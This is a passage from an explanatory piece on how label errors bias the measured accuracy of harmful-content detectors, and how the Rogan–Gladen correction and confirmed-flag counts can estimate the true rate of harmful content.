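| SA | 54% | 9% | 49% |

Only precision still shows that the first detector is perfect. It appears to miss ten harmful items in every eleven, and its J is barely different from that of the running example. Its SA is only slightly better than that of a detector that does nothing.

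The distortion goes the other way if the reviewers and the detector make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, the reviewers wrongly label as harmful the same 999 items that the detector in the running example wrongly flags. That detector would then appear to have a precision of 100% and a true positive rate of 99%, far better than the perfect detector would appear. Something close to this could happen if an AI model similar to the detector supplied the labels.

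Having a second reviewer check the 1,099 items labelled "harmful" takes little work compared with labelling 100,000 items. If the second reviewer also wrongly labels 1% of harmless items as harmful, independently of the first, about ten false labels remain beside the 100 true ones. Checking only the items on which the labels and the detector disagree would save more time, but would miss every mistake they share.

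One extra check is not enough when harm is very rare. In the sample of 9.9 million passed items, two independent reviews, each with a 1% error rate, would still wrongly count about 990 harmless items as misses, alongside the ten real ones. A third review would reduce the 990 to about ten, but reviews are seldom independent, because an ambiguous image is likely to mislead several people.

Disagreement over labels may also explain some of Google's unconfirmed flags. PhotoDNA is estimated to produce at most one false positive in 50 billion. If Google's matching were as reliable, 18 false matches in 2023 would imply that Google had scanned about 900 billion items. It seems more likely that the tool matched the images correctly and Google's reviewers disagreed with whoever had put them on file.

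### Correcting a count of flags

A company that can't label enough items might try to estimate the base rate from the flags alone. Collot and colleagues' formula for the rate a judge measures applies to any detector, so the flag rate f is FPR + J × π. Solving for the base rate gives

π = (f − FPR) ÷ J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the flags that a detector would raise if nothing were harmful, then scales up the rest to allow for misses. In the running example, it gives the correct answer, (1.089% − 1%) ÷ 0.89 = 0.1%.

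That answer depends on knowing the false positive rate almost exactly. If the publisher had measured it as 0.9%, the formula would give a base rate of 0.21%, while a measurement of 1.1% would give an impossible result slightly below zero. Measuring a 1% false positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 3.8 million correctly labelled harmless items. Even with perfectly known error rates, ordinary variation in the number of flags among 100,000 items would give a margin of error of about 0.07 percentage points on an estimate of 0.1%.

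The correction works much better for common harms. If 10% of items were harmful, the detector in the running example would flag 9.9% of all items. A test on 1,000 harmless items might only narrow the false positive rate to between 0.5% and 1.8%, but the estimated base rate would still be between about 9% and 10.5%.

The formula also assumes that the error rates measured in testing hold in real traffic. The false positive rate of Fomin's classifier varied widely between harmless collections, and a much smaller difference would ruin an estimate of 0.1%. The correction is also unreliable for a weak detector because the formula divides by J. As J approaches zero, small errors in the flag rate cause large errors in the estimate. Replacing negative estimates with zero removes impossible values but makes the average of many estimates too high.

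Reviewing the flags avoids the subtraction. The share of all items that reviewers confirm as harmful is π × TPR, so

π = confirmed share ÷ TPR

In the running example, this is 0.09% ÷ 0.9, which is again 0.1%. If a test on 100 harmful items put the true positive rate between 83% and 94%, the estimate would vary only from 0.096% to 0.108%. The test items must still resemble the harm in real traffic, or the true positive rate will be wrong. For Microsoft's 0.00027%, the base rate would be 0.00054% if its tools recognise half of the abuse material and 0.0027% if they recognise a tenth.
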